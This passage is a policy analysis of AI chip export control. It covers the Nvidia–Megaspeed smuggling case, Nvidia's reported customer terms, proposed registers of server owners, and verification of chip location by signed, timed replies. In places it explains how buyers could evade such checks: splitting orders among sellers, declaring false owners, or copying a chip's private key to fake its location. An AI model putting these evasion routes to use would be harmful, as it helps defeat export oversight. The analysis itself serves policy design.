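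The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. According to the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

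The timeline below combines the government's joint statement with Teter's testimony and later press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia reviews Megaspeed and accepts it as a customer |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its own monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
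| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to both the government and Nvidia |
| October 2025 | Teter orders a block on sales, according to his testimony |
| November 2026 | The US government blacklists Megaspeed |

The two dates given for the block, June and October, are hard to reconcile. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) cites the transcript of Teter's interview, in which he could not recall a block in June. Teter said he acted in October, when an Nvidia team could not complete a physical check at a site in Malaysia. If October is correct, Nvidia took about five months to block a customer after investigators asked for its sales records.

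Accounts of the failed check also differ. AsiaOne reported that Megaspeed had denied Nvidia access. In Evans's account, the team heard that the Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place. A refusal by Megaspeed would be a much clearer warning sign. Either way, Nvidia could not confirm where the chips were, so it stopped sales, but it did not tell the US government that it had.

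*Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority, reports that Teter indicated Nvidia might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. A blocked customer could then have tried to buy the same chips inside another company's servers. The summary adds that in 2025 Teter might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are few compared with Nvidia's sales, but they would fill six eight-chip servers. If the chips were B300s, each server could run a separate private copy of Kimi K3.

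Nvidia has a reasonable defence on what it knew. BIS can notify a seller, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed and that its block was voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration didn't share its concerns with Nvidia. When Teter asked enforcement officials about the investigation in 2025, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss it.

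The government suspected Megaspeed, but officials may have had good reason to stay silent, since a warning to Nvidia could have reached Megaspeed. Their silence meant that Nvidia, which could have stopped the sales, had no formal instruction to do so.

Much of the case remains unproven. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Blackwell chips had turned up in a Chinese data centre with ties to Megaspeed. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful". Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that the police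 were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

In the United States, the Justice Department leads a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November, and the government's joint statement six days later announced none. The department has since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026).

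### The conflict of interest

Any seller that vets its own customers has a financial reason to approve them.

The committee's summary describes a 2025 meeting about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. She and Jensen Huang attended, along with two senior Nvidia executives and a lawyer for Megaspeed. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was happening. He spoke to Megaspeed's lawyer and to Alice Huang, then contacted the head of BIS. The committee asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility".

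It's also unclear who had the final say on vetting. Schifrin (2026), in *'Willful blindness'*, reported that Huang denied a role in critical vetting procedures. The committee's chair said that Huang had named Teter as the executive ultimately responsible for export compliance. Teter testified that he told Huang about the Megaspeed block "right away" and that Huang accepted it. Huang had told the committees a day earlier that he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). On Teter's account, the compliance decision stood, but it still went to a chief executive with a personal interest in the customer. Requiring such executives to disclose the interest and stand aside would deal with that problem, but the company would still have a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

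The terms for selling H200 chips to China show the commercial conflict. Teter testified that around early 2026 the head of BIS sent him proposed conditions for these sales and asked for help working out the terms. Teter sent a draft to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits and joined a call with US agencies to explain their position.

Regulators often ask industry whether a rule is workable, and here the advice came from the seller and from the buyers whom the conditions would restrict. A member of Congress asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to limit some customer screening to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, but said that closer checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. Evans also reports that Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where the H200s had gone. Nvidia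 had shipped relatively few H200s before the trade stopped.

### What Huang told Congress

Huang had long denied that smuggling was a problem. In May 2025 he told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and pointed to the size and weight of Nvidia's systems. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) contrasts his earlier certainty with his answers on 1 December 2026, when House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours and he mostly said that he did not know or did not recall.

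Huang's prepared statement that day was narrower than his earlier denials. He said he believed that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. By the end of the session, according to Meeks, Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

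Two days later, Huang repeated the admission in public, before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

These statements can all be true. Whether a sale breaks export law often depends on what the seller knows, so a company can obey the law while smugglers move its products. Huang made a general admission and conceded nothing about Megaspeed. When asked whether Megaspeed had diverted chips, Teter said, "I don't think I know that even today."

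Asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold, Teter answered "Every one? No", according to Bardella (2026), in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap*. He compared the chips to Dell laptops and to Toyota trucks, some of which have ended up with the militant group ISIS. The comparison fairly describes normal commerce, but it is less persuasive as a reason to leave things as they are, because a single AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and AI servers have far fewer buyers than laptops.

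### Nvidia's terms for its customers

Nvidia was tightening its terms while Congress examined its past sales. It has not published them, so the details come from press reports, several of which rely on anonymous sources. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) and *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cover the limits on Chinese business. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) covers the other terms.

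| Reported condition | Original outlet | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers | Financial Times, 3 November 2026 | New contracts only; Nvidia gave the instruction verbally |
| Cloud companies must not rent any capacity to Chinese customers | CNBC, 26 November 2026 | Set by companies that sell Nvidia's chips |
| Neoclouds must hand over customer lists and each customer's capacity needs | The Information, November 2026 | Before Nvidia allocates any chips |
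| Nvidia can reclaim chips | The Information, November 2026 | If the data centre falls behind schedule |
| Manufacturers must stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | Financial Times, November 2026 | While Nvidia works out how to comply with the new export rule |

Reports differ on whether the first limit is a share of services, revenue or rented chips, and the measure used can determine whether a provider complies. Suppose a provider rents 60% of its chips to Chinese companies at $5 an hour and the other 40% to everyone else at $8. Chinese customers then use most of the chips but bring in only 48% of the revenue, so the provider would pass a test based on revenue but fail one based on rented chips.

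A percentage limit also doesn't cap the total. A provider with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit. That is about 22 times the amount that now requires a US licence under the remote-access rule. A provider with 100 chips that rented 60 to a Chinese company would break Nvidia's limit while staying well below the government's threshold.

Nvidia can reportedly reclaim chips if construction is delayed, apparently to keep scarce chips from sitting idle. The reported terms do not allow it to take chips back because a customer has misused them. A contract could add that power, but someone would still have to discover the misuse and recover the hardware.

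The demand for customer lists is a bigger change, because the lists give Nvidia information about people it does not sell to. Megaspeed was a cloud company, so a similar demand in 2023 might have prompted questions about who would use its chips. But the lists contain only what the neocloud chooses to disclose, and a company willing to smuggle chips could also invent customers.

Nvidia can make these demands because buyers want more chips than it can supply. A neocloud that refuses may lose its place in the queue and has few comparable products to turn to. Political pressure also helped. Nvidia set the 51% limit as Washington was moving to restrict remote access, and introduced the stricter terms once the rule was in force.

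The same episode shows how much revenue Nvidia could lose by refusing sales. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10% to 14% of its latest quarterly data-centre revenue, annualised. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will have more reason to accept doubtful customers, and those it turns away will have more alternatives.

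Legitimate cloud companies bear much of the burden. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, described foreign providers scrambling to respond to the 51% limit and quoted a comment that it "will definitely hurt business". Shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave fell by 27% and 20% in the second half of November. Providers that comply must also give commercially sensitive lists to a supplier that decides which of their competitors get chips and helps finance some of those competitors.

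The terms have little bearing on private racks, because a company that buys servers for its own staff has no rental customers to list and no Chinese share of revenue to limit. Nvidia could ask such a buyer what it plans to do with the servers, but the reported terms don't require that.

Resale further weakens sellers' oversight of their customers. Thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the remote-access rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. The new owners may not have made any promises to Nvidia, and a private buyer who gets a server this way may never appear in Nvidia's records.

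## Could domestic buyers of AI servers be identified and recorded?

An American company that buys AI servers for its own staff may appear only in its supplier's sales records, and no federal register shows who owns the machines. A government that wanted this information could require server sellers to verify who their customers are and keep records, as know-your-customer (KYC) rules require of banks. Adding up one buyer's purchases from several sellers would be harder, as would tracking servers after their first owner sells them.

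### How banks came to know their customers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required US banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. Later laws, notably the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, added much of what people now call KYC. Four parts of it would matter to a server seller:

- **Identity:** the bank collects a customer's name, address and identification number and checks them against documents or databases.
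- **Beneficial owner:** if the customer is a company, the bank finds out which people ultimately own or control it. US rules generally set the ownership test at 25%.
- **Risk rating:** the bank judges how likely a customer is to misuse the account and examines riskier customers more closely.
- **Suspicious-activity report:** the bank tells the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about transactions that look criminal, without telling the customer.

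Few banks complied with the early reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

### Applying KYC to cloud companies

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks to their largest AI customers. A provider would identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, check the details against government registries and ask broadly what the computing power was for. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as those with unclear funding. Regulators could order the provider to pause or stop the service.

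These duties would start at a threshold of total computing operations, initially set near the number used to train models such as GPT-4. Cloud companies could track each customer's total from billing records. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

That threshold would miss almost every private rack. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A B300 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, 64 of them would take about 11 years to perform as many operations. Egan and Heim addressed training and left inference out of their proposal.

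In January 2024 BIS proposed a broader rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer and, as Miller Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains, of its beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. In an earlier consultation, companies had told BIS that providers did not all collect the same customer data, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

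Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected a final rule by the end of that year, but BIS does not appear to have issued one. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed but not final, though the entry's text dates from March 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025, but the identity checks rest on an older order, which he signed in 2021. Even a final rule would not have covered domestic customers or anyone who bought a server outright.

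### What changes when the product is a server

Egan and Heim preferred to regulate cloud access partly because a provider can cut it off at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip it has exported. They raised the possibility of including hardware providers, which they thought would probably need new executive authority, but left it for further research.

A server seller therefore has to make its checks before delivery. Unlike a cloud company, it can't count the operations a customer has used, so the scheme's threshold would have to rely on a measure of the machine's capacity, such as total processing performance (TPP) or memory.

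### How a register could work

Researchers have proposed several registers of AI chips, mostly to find large training projects or to support international agreements. These proposals could be adapted for domestic sales.

The first step is to decide which products count. The export-control entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them already provide a list. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting any tracking to chips, or quantities of chips, that raise fewer concerns about individuals' privacy. That would probably exclude a gamer with one graphics card. Since total processing performance (TPP) ignores memory, a register meant to cover inference on large models might also need a memory threshold.

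A register would need to identify each chip, and Sastry and colleagues propose adding a physical identifier during production. Registering chips rather than whole servers makes sense because an owner can move chips from one machine to another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes starting the record at the factory and keeping serial numbers, owners, declared uses and transfers in a central database. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such registers as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips of this class as of 2023.

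The law would also have to specify who reports. Nvidia knows which chips it has sold but often doesn't know the final buyer. Dell knows which chips are in each server. The distributor or reseller that signs the last contract is best placed to check the customer. All three could report their own transfers, and the company that sells to the end user would do the full identity check. There is some precedent for a reporting form. Miller Chevalier notes that BIS created a KYC vetting form in its January 2025 rule for foundries and packaging companies.

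The register would group purchases by beneficial owner over a set period, such as 12 months, whichever company made the sale. Egan and Heim discuss an alternative, private set intersection, which lets companies find names on both their lists without revealing the rest. That could show two sellers that they share a customer, but they would still need a way to add up the quantities that customer bought, which a central register could do directly.

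When a server changed hands, the old owner would report the sale and the new owner would go through the same checks. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which gives owners a reason to report sales promptly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose licences that name each recipient. Companies with good compliance records could be exempted if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. Officials would also verify that chips declared broken or obsolete had left service.

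The scheme needs rules on who may read the register. A seller only needs to know whether it may complete a sale, so the system could return that answer without showing what competitors had sold. Regulators would need the totals. Police could request individual records for an investigation, and the system would log every search.

### What cash reports and drug orders show

US banks must report a customer's cash transactions if they total more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014.

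A fixed TPP threshold would have a similar flaw, because chips keep getting faster. A buyer would need 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips to exceed 1 million TPP, but only 19 of the newer B300s. Regulators would have to review the threshold regularly, or the register would cover smaller and smaller installations.

Customers soon learned to stay below the cash threshold by splitting their deposits. This practice, called structuring, has been a crime since 1986 if done to avoid a report, even when the money comes from a legal source. A similar offence for server purchases would deter some buyers, but prosecutors would first need to discover that the separate orders were parts of one purchase.

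Server sellers would have to record every covered sale, including sales of single servers, because a buyer could otherwise avoid notice by splitting purchases among several sellers. Cash reporting has a similar gap. Banks can add up a customer's deposits across their own branches but can't see deposits at other banks, so someone who pays $9,000 into each of three banks may trigger no cash report, although an alert bank could file a suspicious-activity report. FinCEN can't total transactions that nobody has reported. If sellers recorded every covered sale, the threshold would determine which buyers officials examined, rather than which sales they learned about.

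The rules for drug wholesalers depend more on judgement. Federal regulations require wholesalers of controlled drugs to look for suspicious orders and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). These include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

During the opioid epidemic, wholesalers supplied huge quantities of painkillers and reported few orders as suspicious. McKesson, one of the largest, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. The Justice Department later alleged that McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson paid another $150 million in 2017. In 2022 it and two other wholesalers, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, finalised a settlement with states and local governments for up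 to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing.

The first penalty was evidently too small to change McKesson's conduct, whereas the $500,000 fine had changed how banks behaved. The cases also showed that each wholesaler could see only its own sales to a pharmacy. The DEA could work out how many pills the pharmacy had bought in total, because wholesalers reported their opioid sales to its database. Congress told the DEA in 2018 to share more of this information with wholesalers, and the 2022 settlement required the three companies to set up an independent clearinghouse to combine their data.

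Server sellers would find it harder than drug wholesalers to recognise a suspicious order. A wholesaler can compare a pharmacy's order with the pharmacy's past purchases and the size of the town. But a company may buy AI servers only once in several years, and eight servers could be a reasonable order for a hospital group or a small start-up. Sellers would therefore have to rely mainly on a fixed threshold, though they could also report suspicious orders, for example when a buyer can't explain where it will install the machines.

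### Sixty-four chips from eight sellers

Suppose the law requires a closer look at anyone who acquires more than 1 million TPP within 12 months. A buyer wants 64 B300 chips, which come in eight servers and could run eight separate copies of Kimi K3. Each server has a TPP of about 432,000, so the purchase totals roughly 3.5 million. The buyer orders one server from each of eight sellers.

| How the buyer orders | Sellers check only their own sales | Sellers share a register |
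|---|---|---|
| One order for eight servers | The seller reports the buyer | The seller reports the buyer |
| Eight orders in one company's name | Nobody reports, since each seller's total is 432,000 | The third order brings the total to about 1.3 million and triggers a check |
| Eight companies that declare the same owner | Nobody reports | The third order triggers a check |
| Eight companies that declare different, false owners | Nobody reports | No check, unless something else links the orders |

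Without a shared register, a buyer who openly places a single order faces more scrutiny than one who splits the same order into smaller ones. If a buyer split an order for eight servers, officials could use the register to intervene after two had been delivered and before the other six left the warehouse.

That depends on when sellers file their records. If they filed at the end of each month, a buyer who placed all eight orders in one week might have every server before anyone added up the orders. To prevent this, sellers would have to check the register before delivery, and the register would have to include orders that other sellers had accepted but not yet shipped.

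In the last case, a common delivery address, bank account or technician might still link the eight companies. A buyer could avoid even those links by using separate addresses and moving the servers later. The register would then show eight small, apparently unremarkable owners.

### Shell companies, leases and resale

Finding the real owner of an American company has become harder. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced that US companies would be permanently exempt from reporting to the register (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information US owners have already supplied. The first version of this exemption, in March 2025, exempted about 99% of the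 entities that previously had to report, according to GAO.

A server seller would therefore have to rely mainly on what the buyer told it and any documents it could obtain. Banks face the same difficulty. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports the American Bankers Association's view that banks can't carry the burden of identifying the owners of risky companies alone. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 FinCEN proposed a new rule on the information financial firms must collect to verify who owns their business customers, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Better checks by banks could indirectly help server sellers that accepted payment only from verified accounts. The checks would do less to stop straw purchasers like those who bought chips in the Hao Global case, because a straw purchaser is a real company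 with a real owner.

Leasing separates the owner of a server from its user. A finance company may own hundreds of machines that its customers keep on their own premises. A register that recorded only legal owners would list the finance company as a very large buyer and miss its customers. Lessors would have to report who holds each server, as would customers that sublet their machines.

Second-hand sales are harder to supervise because the seller may be an ordinary company with no compliance staff. The law could require such sales to go through a registered dealer, who would check the new owner, but an owner could still sell privately and claim the servers were in storage. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that evading a chip register would take large-scale smuggling or manufacturing, which is true of a project that needs thousands of chips. But a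 private rack needs only eight, and a buyer could find those among the many chips sold before the register began.

Belfield argues that random audits would probably catch diversion without inspectors visiting every site, since a frontier training run needs so many chips. Audits are much less likely to catch small owners. If inspectors visit 5% of registered sites each year, a network that has removed chips from 50 sites has a 92% chance of at least one visit that year, while an owner who has secretly sold the servers from a single site has a 5% chance.

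### The cost and privacy objections

Critics of bank reporting can point to its high costs and low use. In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) put the financial sector's annual compliance costs at $59 billion. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, and GAO had earlier found that law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise the cash reporting threshold to $30,000. Treasury officials are also considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

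The reports have some value to investigators. The IRS found cash reports associated with the main subject in nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure doesn't show how often the reports helped, since people who handle a lot of cash often have one on file. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. A report can still be useful later in an investigation that it did not start, although the Cato Institute (2026) takes such figures as evidence that the system is ineffective.

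A server register would be much smaller. Manufacturers produce millions of AI chips a year, but these are usually sold in servers of eight or more, and a few large companies buy most of them. An identity check also costs little compared with a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Small resellers would bear the heaviest burden because they would need staff and software for a modest number of sales. Regulators could reduce repeated checks by following a change they made for banks in February 2026. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) explains that banks no longer have to verify a company's owners again for every new account, unless new facts cast doubt on the earlier information or the bank's risk procedures require it.

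The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told BIS that good cybersecurity practices would counter abuse of cloud services more effectively than identity checks. This was a real alternative for the 2024 rule because a cloud company can watch its own network for attacks, but a server seller has no comparable way to detect abuse after delivery.

The privacy objection is partly legal. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, for the view that KYC for cloud companies is incompatible with privacy rules. BIS had answered this concern in its 2024 proposal, arguing that the information was either not protected or covered by exceptions.

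Owners would also have reason to worry about leaks, since thieves could use the register to find valuable chips and competitors could see how much computing power a company had. Limiting the register to data-centre hardware, restricting searches and deleting records of scrapped chips would reduce the harm, but the regulator would still need a current list of who owns the chips and where they are.

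### Ownership and use

A KYC check establishes who bought a server, but it relies on the buyer's word about what the server is for. A buyer could write "customer-service chatbot" on the form and load a model for finding software flaws the next day, with no change to the chip's serial number or the owner's identity.

Another kind of register could record how servers are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes one in which data-centre operators record each job, including the model involved and whether the job was training or inference. They warn that an operator could split one large job to look like several small ones, and could probably falsify a register that held few details. The owner of a private rack is also its operator, so the register would be kept by the same person it was meant to supervise.

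An ownership register would be most useful after an incident. If investigators traced an attack to a building, they could look up whose servers were there and who had sold them. They could also ask the owner to account for every chip registered to them.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a more drastic policy of limiting direct sales to small buyers and promoting cloud access instead, because governments would struggle to track chips spread among many small owners. This would keep more AI use on machines whose operators can suspend an account. It would also stop a small clinic from buying a server to keep patient records off other companies' computers, even if it passed every identity check.

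## Can a chip prove where it is?

A register of AI chips would rely on owners to say where their servers are. Chip makers could check by sending each chip a signal that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. The method is precise enough to tell a data centre in Malaysia from one in China, and Congress may require it or an alternative for exported chips. It would help much less with overseeing a private rack in the owner's own country, because such a rack is usually where it is supposed to be and overseers can't learn anything about the model it runs from its location.

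### Keys and signed replies

A location check first has to identify the chip that is responding. During manufacture, the chip maker can store a different secret number, called a private key, in each chip. The chip's circuits should never reveal this key. The maker also records a matching public key, which it can share with anyone.

The chip uses its private key to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to create a new signature. A valid signature therefore shows that the message came from a device holding the private key, and the maker's records link that key to a serial number.

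An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. To attest to its software, a chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it. A checker compares this fingerprint with that of the maker's genuine version, since even a tiny change to the code would produce a different one. On an AI chip, the fingerprint normally covers the low-level software that operates the hardware, not the model the owner loads later.

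Nvidia's chips already seem to have the necessary key. James Petrie, a specialist at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key is embedded in the processors (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

A location check adds a clock to the signed reply:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts timing.
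2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

Because the number is new each time, a smuggler can't record an old reply and play it back.

### From delay to distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the distance to the chip can be at most half of what light covers in the measured time:

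maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 ms places the chip within 100 km of the landmark. A chip 300 km away could not reply that fast, because the signal's round trip alone would take 3 ms. But a chip next to the landmark could also take 3 ms if it waited before answering. Delay therefore gives only an upper bound on distance, so a slow reply proves very little about where the chip is.

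This suits export control, because a smuggler wants a distant chip to look close. Suppose a chip that should be in Malaysia is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from a landmark in Singapore. Its reply would take at least 26 ms. Putting a relay computer in Malaysia wouldn't help the smuggler, since the relay would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

Using several landmarks can narrow the area. If one landmark gets a reply from the chip in 1 ms, the chip must be within a circle of about 31,400 square km. If a second landmark 150 km away also gets a reply in 1 ms, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area of about 4,500 square km. A third landmark in another direction could narrow the area further.

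The estimate is less precise on real networks because cables follow roads and coastlines, and equipment along the route adds delay. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore in a straight line. If the cable between them ran for 450 km and the equipment added 1.5 ms, a reply would take 6 ms and the upper bound would be 600 km. That bound is nearly double the true distance but still rules out Shenzhen. There is less room for error near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than about 1.4 ms to show that the chip is not in China.

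The measured delay also includes the time the chip spends calculating its signature, and each millisecond of that adds 100 km to the bound. The landmark's operator could subtract a standard allowance, but a smuggler who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the bound allows.

Radio signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could send signals faster than fibre allows. A cautious operator would use the higher speed to calculate distances, which makes every bound 50% larger.

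| Round-trip time | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km (20 miles) | 48 km |
| 0.8 ms | 80 km (50 miles) | 120 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't penetrate data-centre walls and that smugglers could fake them.

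### How well does it work?

The timing method is older than the interest in AI chips. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues used it to estimate the locations of 2,269 commercial proxy servers, which relay internet traffic to hide where it comes from. They found that about a third were definitely not in the countries their operators advertised. For another third, the measurements were inconclusive. If a similar share of AI chips gave inconclusive results, inspectors would have many sites to visit.

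*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, compared several ways to check a chip's location and concluded that delay-based schemes were the most promising. Developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using Google's ordinary cloud service for the landmarks. The demonstration shows that existing chips can give timed, signed replies, but not how the system would perform across millions of chips whose owners might be trying to defeat it.

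The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another trade publication. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, uses a figure of about 50 miles. Even accuracy of 20 miles requires a reply in about a third of a millisecond, so a landmark would have to be close by. Neither level of accuracy is enough to distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

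The most serious weakness is that the key could be copied. If smugglers copied it from a chip in Shenzhen to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could sign the random number itself and reply on time. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype recognised known chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and millions of chips may be harder to tell apart.

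A smuggler would have to extract a separate key from every chip. That might be too slow for a shipment of 10,000 chips but worth the effort for a single server with eight.

The landmarks would be cheap compared with the chips. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the system needs 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The low end is less than the reported black-market price of one rack of B300s. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

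CSET found that timed checks were more cost-effective than physical inspections, and that the best system would probably combine timed checks with a few visits. Each method can catch cheating that the other misses. Dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case might fool an inspector, but they could not produce a signed reply. If smugglers had copied a chip's key, a visit could show that the chip itself was missing.

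### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool that can perform some of these checks. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as a managed service that is also available as an open-source project. It shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the health of the machines and uses cryptography to verify that the chips are genuine and unaltered.

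EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines communication delays with telemetry, the readings a server produces about its own condition and operation, to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. Open code lets outsiders examine what the software reports, but it also lets a dishonest owner write an altered version. The signature from inside the chip therefore matters more than anything the surrounding software reports.

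On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, few compared with the millions of AI chips manufactured each year.

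The announcement left out details that will determine how useful the requirement is. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. It also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside an audit. If a government learned about a missing chip only at the next audit, it might be months too late to recover the chip.

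Nvidia says that attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to the same report. That excludes the older H100s and H200s in the Hao Global smuggling case, although the H100 demonstration suggests that those chips could support a similar check.

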